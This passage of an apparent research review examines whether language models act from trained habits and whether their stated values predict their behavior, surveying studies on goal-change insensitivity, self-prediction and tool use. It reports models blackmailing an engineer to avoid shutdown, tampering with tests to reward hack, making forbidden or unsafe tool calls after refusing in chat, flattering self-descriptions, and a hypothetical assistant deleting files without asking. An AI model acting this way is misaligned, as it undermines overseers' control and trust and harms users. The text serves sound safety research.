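To find evidence of a habit, researchers have to vary the conditions between runs. If the assistant deletes files out of habit, it should more often delete them without asking in jobs that resemble its training than in equally difficult jobs that don't. It should often keep deleting files even when that no longer serves the user's goal. Both tendencies should be strongest when it acts without writing out its reasoning. In unfamiliar jobs, its actions should depend more on its stated values.

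Wood and colleagues say that habit memory brings a specific response to mind quickly and is slow to change. The predictions about goals and reasoning follow from these two features. Persistence after the goal changes is the most informative of the four predictions, as it was in the experiments with people, because the other three have more competing explanations. For example, a model may handle an unfamiliar job differently because it doesn't know how to do it.

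The prediction about unfamiliar jobs is also the least certain. Without a familiar cue, the habit loses its influence, but the model won't necessarily act on its stated values instead. It might follow the nearest familiar pattern or copy something from the prompt.

*Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) builds habits into an agent that imitates people by giving it a list of 571 cues and habitual actions. If the similarity *C* between the present situation and a stored cue is below a threshold *κ*, that habit has no effect. Otherwise, the habit's score is its strength multiplied by (*C* − *κ*) / (1 − *κ*). With an invented threshold of .6 and a strength of .9, the score is .45 at a similarity of .8 and .79 at a similarity of .95. Ordinary language models have no such list, so researchers have to infer from behavior whether training has produced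 anything that works like one.

### Experiments that come close

The nearest thing to a devaluation test is in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, by Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned seven models on records of completed tasks in three simulated environments (household chores, science exercises and online shopping). They then took a point partway through a task and changed the task to one for which the recorded next action was wrong, leaving the rest of the prompt the same. For example, an agent might be holding a phone next to a drawer when its task is now to put two phones in a safe. They counted how often the model still took the recorded action.

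That share rose during fine-tuning in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. The average across all 21 rose from 2.7 percent before fine-tuning to 5.3 percent after 20 training steps and 19.3 percent after 800. The largest figure was 55 percent, for the model Ministral-8B doing household chores. When one smaller model was trained with reinforcement learning instead, its share rose in all three environments, from 10 to 35 percent in the shopping one.

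These results are fairly good evidence that more training on a task can make a model less responsive to a change of goal. De Wit and colleagues looked for a similar effect in people five times and didn't find it. Some of the increase may come from format errors, which counted as not taking the old action and are probably more common before fine-tuning. Starting the comparison at step 20 reduces this problem, and the share still rose in the same 20 combinations.

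The models also responded to the new goal much of the time. When Liu and colleagues trained one model on all three environments together, 78 percent of its responses in the shopping environment matched a verified step toward the new goal, and 11 percent repeated the old action. To judge how much a model follows its goal, we also need to know how often it takes the old action under the original task. A fall from 95 to 15 percent when the goal changes would show that the goal affects the model's behavior far more than a fall from 20 to 15 percent would.

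Restating the goal didn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues trained a model on examples that began by restating the task, but old actions still became more common as training went on. In one response, the model correctly restated that the two phones belonged in the safe and then put a phone in the drawer. Old actions became less frequent with a different training method, which penalized the model for becoming less sensitive to the task than it had been at the start.

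Liu and colleagues also replaced the task with "xxxx" and let models ask what the task was. In household states that suggested an obvious next step, GPT-5.6 Sol acted without asking in 99.7 percent of responses, compared with 28.9 percent in states that left a choice open. This fits the idea that context prompts action, but the model may have inferred the goal from what it had already done, as one might reasonably guess that a person standing by a shelf with a book in her hand is going to put it there.

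In another experiment, reported in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026) had four models choose repeatedly between two rock-paper-scissors opponents. For 40 rounds, one opponent gave the model a 70 percent chance of winning, and for the next 40 the other did. Some prompts included a remark that the first opponent wasn't very good. With this remark, all four models were slow to respond to the switch. GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 hardly responded, while Claude Opus 4.5 stayed fairly flexible. Turning on extended reasoning had limited effects, which differed between models. But the models were following a rule from the prompt, so their persistence looks more like reliance on outdated advice than a habit from training.

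The Stroop task sets a familiar response against an instruction more directly. People see a color word in a different color and have to name the color instead of reading the word. *CogBattery* (2026) used a text version, in which models wrongly answered with the word on 38 percent of these trials, compared with 4 percent for people. This gap was much smaller for larger models. In another task, which required holding back a response, the nine largest models never failed, while people failed on 21 percent of trials. These large models were better at withholding a response than at replacing one, as were the people in Rafei and colleagues' experiment. But the word in the Stroop task is in the prompt, so a model that answers with it may only be copying.

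### A test for the assistant that deletes files

Researchers can copy a language model and give each copy different practice, which they can't do with people. To test for a deletion habit, they could fine-tune one copy of the assistant on thousands of software cleanups in which it deletes old files without asking, and a second copy on the same number of cleanups of museum image archives. Then they would test both copies in both settings. Each setting is familiar to one copy and unfamiliar to the other, so differences between the settings in difficulty or risk should largely cancel out.

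Before the test, the researchers would ask each copy whether it would check with the user before deleting files in that setting. Suppose both copies still say yes 95 percent of the time. The researchers would then run the jobs with written reasoning on and off, and with two versions of the goal. In one version the user needs disk space, and in the other the disk has plenty of room and an auditor needs the old files. The rest of the prompt stays the same. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) uses similar matched prompts, which differ only in what happens if the model succeeds. Judges then compare the work without knowing which outcome it was for.

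The researchers would score only the model's first relevant action, recording whether it asks, deletes without asking, or does something else. The model would get no feedback after the goal changes, for the same reason that the rats' lever delivers no food.

The table shows invented results, averaged over the two copies.

| | Deletes without asking, space needed | Deletes without asking, files needed | Share of deletions that remains |
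|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar job, no reasoning | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| Familiar job, reasoning | 50% | 15% | 30% |
| Unfamiliar job, no reasoning | 30% | 9% | 30% |
| Unfamiliar job, reasoning | 20% | 2% | 10% |

These numbers would support the habit hypothesis. Without reasoning, three quarters of the deletions in familiar jobs continue after they become harmful, compared with 30 percent of those in unfamiliar jobs. The percentage-point drops would not show this difference. The deletion rate falls by 20 points in familiar jobs and 21 in unfamiliar ones, but the rate in unfamiliar jobs started at 30 percent and could not fall as far.

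If deletions in familiar jobs instead fell from 80 percent to 2 percent when the auditor needed the files, the assistant would be following the user's goal. It would still be breaking its word about asking, but habit would be a poor explanation. If both copies deleted equally often in both settings, they would have a general tendency to delete that doesn't depend on a familiar context. The researchers should also include copies with only a few training examples. If those copies persist just as much, long practice isn't the cause.

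The assistant might also persist because it didn't understand the new goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect limited ability, so the researchers should check that each copy can explain what the user wants and can do the job correctly when told exactly which steps to take. Passing these checks would not prove that the model uses what it knows. In *Represented but Not Used* (2026), researchers could tell from models' internal activity which actions were more valuable, but the models didn't reliably choose them. A habit could cause that kind of failure, but so could other things, so the researchers also need the comparison between familiar and unfamiliar jobs.

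The table alone can't show that professed values determine what the assistant does in unfamiliar jobs. The assistant asks more often there, as it said it would, but it may just be more cautious in new situations. To find out, researchers could change only the professed value, by training some copies to say that they ask first and others to say that they go ahead, without any examples of file jobs. Suppose the copies that say they ask first then delete without asking in 80 percent of familiar jobs and 30 percent of unfamiliar ones, while the other copies do so in 84 percent and 70 percent. The professed value would then make a difference of 4 percentage points in familiar jobs, where the habit is strong, and 40 points in unfamiliar ones, where it isn't. If the two groups behaved alike in both kinds of job, the professed value would be a trained answer with no influence on what the assistant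 does.

Researchers would need to test the assistant on many different jobs, as well as over many runs. If 200 runs came from 40 jobs with five runs each, all five runs of a job would share whatever is peculiar about it. The researchers should therefore base their margins of error on the 40 jobs rather than the 200 runs, since running the same job another hundred times would reveal little about how the assistant handles a different job.

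## Do language models' professed values predict what they do?

If a coding assistant says it always checks before deleting files, a company might want to rely on that answer instead of testing it on hundreds of cleanup jobs. In 2025 and 2026, many researchers compared what models say about themselves with what they do, and most found a gap. But in some of these studies the model only picked a described action from a list, which is closer to answering a second questionnaire than to taking the action.

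### When the model picks an action from a list

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked models about 56 values, such as loyalty, wealth and social power, from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Each prompt told the model to imagine it was from one of 12 countries and named one of 11 topics, such as health or religion. In one prompt, the model said how far it agreed with the value. In another, it chose between two short descriptions of behavior, one meant to express the value and the other to reject it. A language model had written the descriptions. The researchers averaged the answers over eight wordings of each prompt.

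Three measures compare the two answers. The alignment rate is an F1 score computed after sorting every answer into agree or disagree. If a model disagrees with the value in both tasks *n* times and gives mismatched answers *m* times, the rate is 2*n* / (2*n* + *m*). The alignment distance is |*v* − *a*|, where *v* is the stated value and *a* the chosen action, both on the same scale. The alignment ranking lists the 56 values from the largest distance to the smallest within a country or topic.

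The alignment rate ranged from .18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to .56 for GPT-4o mini, and guessing would score about .30. These figures overstate the gap because the formula leaves out every case in which the model agreed with the value both times, and models agreed with most values. Each model's two answers mismatched in 14 to 19 percent of all 7,392 combinations of country, topic and value. If a model disagreed with a value 20 percent of the time in each task and its two answers were unrelated, they would mismatch 32 percent of the time (2 × .20 × .80).

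Some of the mismatches probably come from the descriptions. People from nine of the countries checked 90 of them for Shen and colleagues and judged that 12 percent did not accurately show agreement or disagreement with the value. The models also differed in the kind of mismatch they produced. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did the opposite, endorsing a value and then choosing the action against it (903 of 1,106).

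In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 Reddit posts in which people asked for advice about work, money, education, relationships or ethics. For each post, two language models wrote actions expressing each of Schwartz's ten broad values, which include security, benevolence and power. The researchers arranged these actions into 15,000 four-option questions and asked ten models to choose the most appropriate action. The models also filled in a 40-item questionnaire about their own values.

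Each model's profile records how often it chose the actions linked to each of ten values. These profiles were almost identical across the ten models, with correlations of .99 to 1.00. But a model's choices correlated only .32 on average with its questionnaire answers, compared with .41 for 47 Americans who did both tasks. Each correlation is based on just ten values, so a 95 percent interval around .32 runs from about −.39 to .79. Testing ten models barely narrows that interval because their choices were nearly identical.

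The choices may also reveal little about the models' own values. On average, people's choices matched the models' almost perfectly (.99), as they would if some options were better advice. In one post, a parent objects to an ex-partner's plan to introduce their son to a new girlfriend. The options include proposing a meeting about what they had agreed and reminding the ex-partner of family traditions. A model could choose the meeting because it is more likely to work, regardless of how much the model says it values tradition.

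Huang and colleagues also assigned values to four of the models. The models correctly identified the action that best reflected a given value 88.7 percent of the time. When told to answer as someone who strongly holds that value, they were less accurate. The drop was largest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 3.9 percent on average and 6.6 percent for achievement. The researchers call this role-play resistance. They also report drops of up to 10 percent on questions that a model had first answered correctly, but accuracy on those questions could only fall. The smaller drops may not show resistance either, since someone who strongly values achievement doesn't always take the most ambitious option.

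Other studies compare stated preferences, meaning what a model endorses in general, with revealed preferences, meaning what it chooses in a particular case. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) is an early example. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that its particular cases were hypothetical. The model first said whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then whether it would divert a trolley, but it had little reason to think the trolley was real.

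Part of the gap between models' stated preferences and their choices also comes from which answers the researchers allow. Most of these studies force a choice between two options, so a model with no preference has to pick one anyway. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that stated preferences predicted forced choices much better when models could give a neutral answer to the general question. When models could also stay neutral in the particular cases, many kept answering that it depends, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

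### When the model does the task

Studies that observe what a model does are better evidence, and most of them also find that its answers predict little of its behavior. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models two standard questionnaires, on personality and self-control, and then short exercises adapted from psychology. In one, the model decided how many cards to turn over when each could win or lose points. In another, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw a user disagree. About 24 percent of the links between traits and behavior were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those ran in the direction expected from studies of people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable made it describe itself as far more agreeable but hardly affected how often it gave in to the user.

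The results for individual models were almost certain to look weak. Han and colleagues put the same questions to each model 27 times and tested whether differences in its answers went with differences in its behavior, after controlling for the system prompt's wording and the output's randomness setting. Most of the remaining variation in a model's answers is chance, and a chance difference in one run can't predict what the model does in another. The expected directions of the relationships are also debatable, since a model's description of itself as agreeable doesn't imply that it will abandon its view of a moral dilemma.

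Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, avoided both problems by comparing models with one another and asking about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. People then rated 2,500 samples of the models' writing. The models' self-descriptions correlated only .09 with these ratings (95 percent interval −.07 to .18), so the use of questionnaires made for people does not fully explain the gap. Wordiness was the partial exception (.40), perhaps because it is easy to define and shows in almost every answer.

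Song and colleagues also asked the models in their benchmark of everyday tasks how they typically behave. The answers matched a model's most common behavior on about half of the 23 tendencies, which is probably better than guessing. For example, the question of when an agent asks the user questions has four possible answers, so a random guess would be right a quarter of the time.

Games allow a more exact comparison, because researchers can calculate what a given set of preferences implies. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to estimate how much weight the models give to their own payoff, a partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. It then used these weights to predict what the models would do in the last round of each game, when there are no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently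 wrong about the model's own payoff. For the partner's payoff and the environment, the size of the error depended on the game and the model.

A model's preferences can also be very consistent without affecting the quality of its work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The rankings inferred from these choices predicted about 94 percent of the models' other choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations after being told that if the work won a competition, the sponsor would fund an outcome they had ranked either high or low. Judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51 percent of the time, no better than chance. The models could have done better, because work they wrote after being told to try hard won 77 percent of its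 comparisons.

This result doesn't clearly show a model failing to act on its values, because developers train assistants to be helpful whoever is asking, much as a conscientious translator works as carefully for a charity she finds dull as for one she loves. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also cites a 2026 study by Slama and others in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but the results for task performance were mixed. Advising on donations is much more like answering a question about preferred outcomes than translating a text well is.

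Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose, so the choices had consequences. The models tended to avoid questions when the asker would probably not welcome an honest answer. The reported effect implies that, given two otherwise similar questions, a model would pick the one with this feature about 14 percent of the time. This fits poorly with a claim to value honesty, although choosing to answer a different question is not lying. The experiment also measured only choices, so it can't show whether the models would have predicted this about themselves.

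### Asking about the exact act

Researchers studying human intentions usually ask people about the same act they later measure. This makes the answers better predictors, as Fishbein and Ajzen argued in reply to Wicker. Most studies of language models instead compare a broad value or trait with a specific choice.

Measuring only a model's general values can exaggerate the gap between what it professes and what it does. Suppose, using invented figures, that a general value correlates .30 with the model's intention in a particular case, that this intention correlates .60 with what the model does, and that the value affects the act only through the intention. The value will then correlate .30 × .60 = .18 with the act. A researcher who saw only that low correlation might conclude that the model ignores what it professes, even though it follows its specific intentions about as well as people do.

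Researchers can also match a broad value with a broad range of acts. If a value correlates .20 with each of 20 acts, and the acts correlate .20 with one another, the value correlates .41 with the average of all 20. Huang and colleagues averaged over thousands of choices, but their comparison has a bigger weakness than breadth, because the questionnaire asked about the model's own values while the scenarios asked what somebody on Reddit should do.

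Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested directly whether more specific questions help. They measured 12 models on nine evaluations, each covering many situations. In one, a user objected to a model's correct answers in various school and university subjects, and the researchers recorded how often the model gave in on each subject. They then asked the model to predict these rates. Some prompts only described the situation, while others showed the exact questions. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates.

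| | Asked about itself | Asked about capable AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | .04 | .16 |
| Exact questions | .24 | .28 |

Models predicted their behavior better when asked about the exact questions, so vague questions do make the gap look larger. But the correlation of .24 is still only about a quarter of the maximum that random error in the measured rates would allow. On some evaluations, even the exact questions show the model only the start of a long task. These correlations also aren't directly comparable to those from studies of human intentions, which compare different people. Each correlation here compares situations for one model, so a model that gives the same prediction for every situation scores zero, even if it is right about its average. When given only a description, Llama 3.3 70B made the same prediction for every subject, that it would never give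 in.

The second column suggests that even the better predictions don't come from self-knowledge. Models predicted their own behavior no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. The average of other models' predictions about themselves was a better predictor (.35), and the other models' actual behavior was the best (.53). Asking models about themselves mainly made their answers more flattering, with estimated rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general.

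One of the evaluations measured reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way the task's author did not intend, for example by tampering with the tests that check its code. When models predicted their own behavior from a description, their predictions were almost unrelated to when they reward hacked (a correlation of .02). Seeing the exact questions raised the correlation to .29. A model's rate of reward hacking correlated .89 with the average rate for other models. So a developer could predict very well which situations would lead a model to cheat by watching other models, but would learn almost nothing by asking the model to describe its conduct in general.

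Blandfort and Pawar included three of the newer large models and found them better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying what set them apart. This contrasts with a hint in the older personality study, where only the largest Qwen model's answers matched its behavior significantly better than chance. The table shows which studies had the model act and how recent their models are.

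| Study | What the model did | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Picked one of two descriptions | 7, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Huang and colleagues | Picked one of four actions | 10, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 |
| Han and colleagues | Short psychology exercises | 12, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B |
| Contreras | Wrote open-ended answers | 25, from 17 developers |
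| *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* | Wrote essays, abstracts, reports and translations | 7, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | Chose a task and started it | 20, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Nine evaluations, from single answers to long tasks | 9, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 (three of them run with and without reasoning) |
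| Song and colleagues | Everyday tasks with tools and a simulated user | 18, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 |

The published results for the two value-action benchmarks include no models from after 2025. Studies of newer models use better measures of behavior, and these models' descriptions of themselves still poorly predict what they do.

### What a gap can mean

Models seem to give fairly stable answers that have little to do with their behavior. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, every model gave nearly the same profile of values in Chinese as in English, with correlations of at least .95, so unstable answers can't explain why the correlation between answers and choices was as low as .32. Wording did have some effect. Rewording the questionnaire changed the scores by about 9 percent, while rewording the scenarios changed the choices by about 2.5 percent. The predictions in *Strangers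 to Themselves* were also consistent when the researchers repeated the questions.

Conflicts between values can look like hypocrisy when researchers ask about one value at a time. In one mismatch that Shen and colleagues describe, a model playing an American endorsed loyalty, then chose to publicly criticize members of its religious group when it disagreed with them. The description contrasted this with unwavering support in every instance, which many loyal people would also reject because they care about honesty too. It would be fairer to ask whether loyalty or honesty matters more in that situation. Blandfort and Pawar tried something similar by presenting choices as conflicts between a model's stated values, but this raised the correlation only to .09, so unrecognized conflicts are probably not the main problem in their evaluations.

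A model may also have the information it needs and fail to use it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents moving around simple grid worlds, and used their reports and internal activity to estimate what they had worked out about their surroundings. This information was often more accurate than their moves, though the paper's measurements don't identify what caused any particular failure. A model could similarly fail to act on a value it professes. For example, an assistant with a rule about asking before it deletes things could delete a folder during a cleanup job because nothing in the job leads it to connect the rule with that folder.

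A habit-like disposition would also produce a gap between what a model professes and what it does, because a familiar situation would prompt the practiced response regardless of the model's professed values. Other models' behavior predicts a model's own behavior well, which fits this idea because models trained on similar material should respond to similar cues. But the same result would appear if some tasks were just easier to cheat on. The most informative of the habit hypothesis's four predictions is that the act continues when it no longer serves the goal, and none of the comparisons described here tested this.

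The results that look most like habit come from Song and colleagues, who told agents to adopt particular ways of working. Some tendencies changed easily and others barely changed, and the same ones tended to be hard to change in different models. A model trained on another model's records also kept much of its original profile. A tendency that continues after the model is told to drop it is harder to attribute to a badly worded questionnaire, though the model may have misunderstood the instruction or been unable to follow it. If the tendencies that are hard to change were also the ones that models describe wrongly, that would be better evidence of habit than either finding alone.

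## Do novelty and deliberation let a model's professed values take control?

A language model's stated values poorly predict its behavior. If habit-like dispositions are the reason, the stated values should predict behavior better when the task is unfamiliar or the model deliberates.

Researchers have tested only parts of this question, and most tests set a trained response against an instruction in the prompt rather than against a professed value. The table therefore gives two verdicts on most of the habit hypothesis's predictions.

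| Prediction | When the trained response conflicts with an instruction | When it conflicts with a professed value |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks prompt the trained response more than unfamiliar ones | Supported | Untested |
| The response continues when it no longer serves the goal | Supported | Untested |
| Written reasoning weakens the response | Contradicted as a general rule | Untested |
| Professed values have more influence in unfamiliar tasks | Does not apply | Untested, though related evidence is discouraging |

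### Familiar tasks and unusual instructions

Companies fine-tune models on tidy examples, such as correct answers, clear lists and well-commented code. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can drop these conventions when a user asks them to. Its 1,012 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, fall into eight types. One task asks for ten pieces of fitness advice without lists or separate paragraphs. Another gives the model ten easy questions and tells it to get exactly five right.

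The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 76 percent in English, and the weakest scored 30 percent. Qwen3-235B-Instruct ranked fifth on IFEval, which tests how well models follow ordinary instructions, but fifteenth on this benchmark. Zhang and colleagues blame "cognitive inertia" from fine-tuning.

That is plausible, but they chose the conventions from their own experience of preparing training data and didn't measure how common each one was in any model's training. Some tasks are also hard for other reasons. For example, getting exactly five of ten questions right requires keeping count. At least one convention was fairly easy to break. When the task was to write code without comments, every model scored above 60 percent in English.

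Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, changed well-known problems so that the usual solution gives the wrong answer. They added conditions to 84 math problems from the AIME competition and the MATH500 benchmark, and wrote 80 variations on ten classic puzzles. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model interpreted this as temporarily infertile and calculated the growing population of the original puzzle. Another prompt said that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, and the model treated this as a typo.

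As in Liu and colleagues' household and shopping tests, each altered problem has one change that makes the usual response wrong. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B solved 73 percent of the original AIME problems and 30 percent of the altered ones. Some of that drop may come from flaws in the altered problems, because the researchers used o4-mini to help check that they were valid, and o4-mini solved only 19 percent of the altered AIME problems. But a person with mathematical expertise also reviewed them, and the way models failed suggests that flaws don't explain the whole drop. Accuracy fell sharply once more than about 40 percent of the paragraphs in a response were closer to the original solution than to the new one.

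These results, along with Liu and colleagues' finding that old actions became more common with more training, support the first two predictions when trained responses conflict with instructions. They don't show that trained responses override professed values, because a model that comments its code has not claimed to value uncommented code.

### Does written reasoning weaken a trained response?

In Hardwick and colleagues' experiment, people needed only 600 milliseconds to override a response they had practiced thousands of times. Written reasoning gives a model much more opportunity to notice that its usual response is wrong, but whether this helps depends on the task.

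The table shows some of Zhang and colleagues' scores for two versions of Qwen3-235B, one that answers directly and one that reasons first.

| Task | English, direct | English, reasoning | Chinese, direct | Chinese, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give deliberately wrong answers | 22% | 58% | 20% | 95% |
| Avoid the usual formatting | 22% | 58% | 39% | 69% |
| Make deliberate mistakes in a text | 36% | 57% | 26% | 71% |
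| Write code without comments | 85% | 80% | 71% | 83% |
| Notice that a question is flawed | 35% | 6% | 45% | 17% |

The reasoning version did much better on the first three types of task, where the instruction said exactly which convention to break. It did much worse when the question contained a mistake that nobody had pointed out. In one such question, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model has to choose how many they make together in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519, so a good response would say that none is right.

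There were only 45 flawed questions in each language, but the reasoning version did worse in both, and so did the reasoning version of a smaller Qwen3 model. However, o3 and GPT-5, which are also reasoning models, each noticed the flaw more than half the time.

The two versions of Qwen3-235B also seem to be separately trained models, which may differ in other ways. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) shows that such comparisons can mislead. It scored 11 models, with reasoning on and off, on a quality it calls warm restraint. Turning reasoning on made three models significantly better and none significantly worse. Scores dropped by a large amount only between separately trained models. But Zhang and colleagues also tested a single model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, with and without reasoning, and it did better with reasoning.

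Jang and colleagues did the same with four models and found the opposite. The table shows the share of altered problems each model solved with reasoning off and then on.

| Model | Puzzles | AIME | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68% → 37% | 43% → 30% | 47% → 31% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% → 38% | 43% → 21% | 54% → 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% → 66% | 52% → 46% | 50% → 48% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% → 53% | 51% → 47% | 36% → 32% |

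Accuracy was lower with reasoning on in 11 of the 12 comparisons and about the same in the other. The drops were large for the Qwen models and mostly small for the other two. The 80 puzzles are variations on only ten originals, so one or two of those could strongly affect the puzzle results. The prompt asked every model to reason step by step even with reasoning off, so the comparison is between short and long reasoning.

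The models usually noticed the altered condition. According to another model used as a judge, Qwen3-32B recognized it in 96 percent of puzzle responses with reasoning on and 84 percent with reasoning off. But it solved far fewer of the puzzles than it recognized as altered. Like the model given the problem about infertile rabbits, it could notice a condition and then reason its way back to the familiar problem.

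Stopping Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) raised the share of altered AIME problems it solved from 30 to 51 percent, but lowered the share of original problems it solved from 73 to 29 percent. Telling the model that the problem contained no typos helped less. It then solved between 36 and 43 percent of the altered problems, depending on the wording.

Reasoning can also make models worse at following ordinary instructions. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models to reason before answering prompts with requirements such as a word limit. Scores fell for all but one of the models on the IFEval benchmark, and for all of them on a more complex one. Llama-3-8B dropped from 75 to 59 percent on IFEval, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped only from 90.6 to 90.2 percent.

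Most of these failures look more like distraction than habit. Models planned the content without accounting for the word limit, or added an explanation that was meant to help but broke a rule. When Li and colleagues read individual responses, they found reasoning did help with some instructions that go against a model's defaults, such as leaving out the final punctuation mark. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' results for explicit instructions.

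These conflicting results may arise because reasoning is also a trained response. Companies often train models to reason by rewarding correct answers to math problems, so a problem that looks familiar may prompt a familiar line of reasoning. More reasoning would then help a model check its answer against an explicit instruction, but hurt when the model has mistaken the problem for a familiar one. Jang and colleagues did not test what causes the rigidity, so this is only a possible explanation. All the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, the results are enough to reject the general claim that written reasoning weakens trained responses.

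### When the decision comes before the reasoning

Reasoning may also fail to help because the model has already settled on a response, which *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls a pre-committed answer. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) suggests that when a prompt hints at an answer, a model may commit to a choice as it reads the prompt and then write a justification for it.

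Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for early decisions in two small models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would call a tool, such as a search engine or a calculator. Given one case in which the model went on to call a tool and one in which it didn't, the probe could tell which was which more than 90 percent of the time, even before the model had written any reasoning. The decision it detected at that point matched the one it detected at the end of the reasoning in over 80 percent of cases.

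This doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect on the decision. Some prompts offered no suitable tool, so the right decision was clear from the start. A probe could predict that decision even if the model reached it through careful reasoning.

The researchers then altered the models' internal activity to push them toward or away from calling a tool. At the strongest setting, this changed between 11 and 79 percent of decisions, and the models often wrote reasoning that supported the new decision. For example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play a song when the only tool was a volume control. Normally the model wrote that it couldn't. After the push, it wrote that the user must want the volume set to 100. However, the push continued while the model was writing its reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether an early leaning would persist through reasoning without the push.

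The timing of decisions also varies. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a model whose reasoning was often sound and took account of the premises, but whose answer ignored them. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe could barely predict a model's decision during the first three quarters of its reasoning, scoring between .64 and .68 (.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The score rose to .98 at the end.

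None of these studies asked the models about their values, so they can't show whether reasoning lets professed values take control.

### Good conduct learned in chat

The evidence on unfamiliar settings comes mainly from models that learned to behave well in conversation and then had to act through tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one case from Anthropic. The company trained its Claude 4 models against harmful behavior almost entirely on conversations without tools. When the models were later tested as agents in fictional dilemmas, they sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

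Kutasov and colleagues considered whether other parts of the training had encouraged this. They concluded that the main problem was that the safety training had not covered such situations, and that the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about AI. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

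Another finding looks more like habit. The researchers added tool descriptions to the safety training conversations and varied the general instructions preceding them. Misbehavior in agent tasks fell substantially, even though the users' requests stayed the same and the tools didn't help answer them. The earlier good behavior seems to have depended partly on superficial features of a chat.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared chat and tool use more directly in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They gave five openly available models harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, first as plain chat and then with tools available. The table shows how often each model refused in chat and, for the requests it refused, how often it made an unsafe tool call in the matching version with tools.

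| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after refusing in chat, neutral prompt | The same, with a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 63% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 37% | 11% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 25% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 8% | 4% |

Command R's figures are low partly because it rarely used tools. It made a tool call in response to only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

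Part of the gap may be due to wording rather than the tools. The tool versions named particular tools, so they were worded differently from the chat versions, and a model may refuse one chat wording of a request but accept another. Gupta and colleagues would have needed to compare two chat wordings of the same request to see how much of the gap wording explains.

They also found a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal, which was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented between 13 and 90 percent of the unsafe tool calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from using tools rather than by making its calls safer.

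Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found conflicts between models' words and actions within a single run. Their paper, *Mind the Gap*, is separate from the study of the same title on neutral answers. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with requests designed to get them to misuse sensitive data. Even with a safety reminder, the model both attempted a forbidden tool call and refused in words in about 5 percent of runs. However, the study judged only the model's final message, so a model that looked up private records and then declined to share them would count as contradicting itself, even if seeing the records had prompted the refusal.

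Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes identified the manipulation in its written reasoning but made the forbidden call anyway. Using an automated keyword search, the researchers found this in 222 of the 254 forbidden-call runs they classified. The count includes only runs where the model made the call, so it doesn't show how often the same kind of reasoning stopped it.

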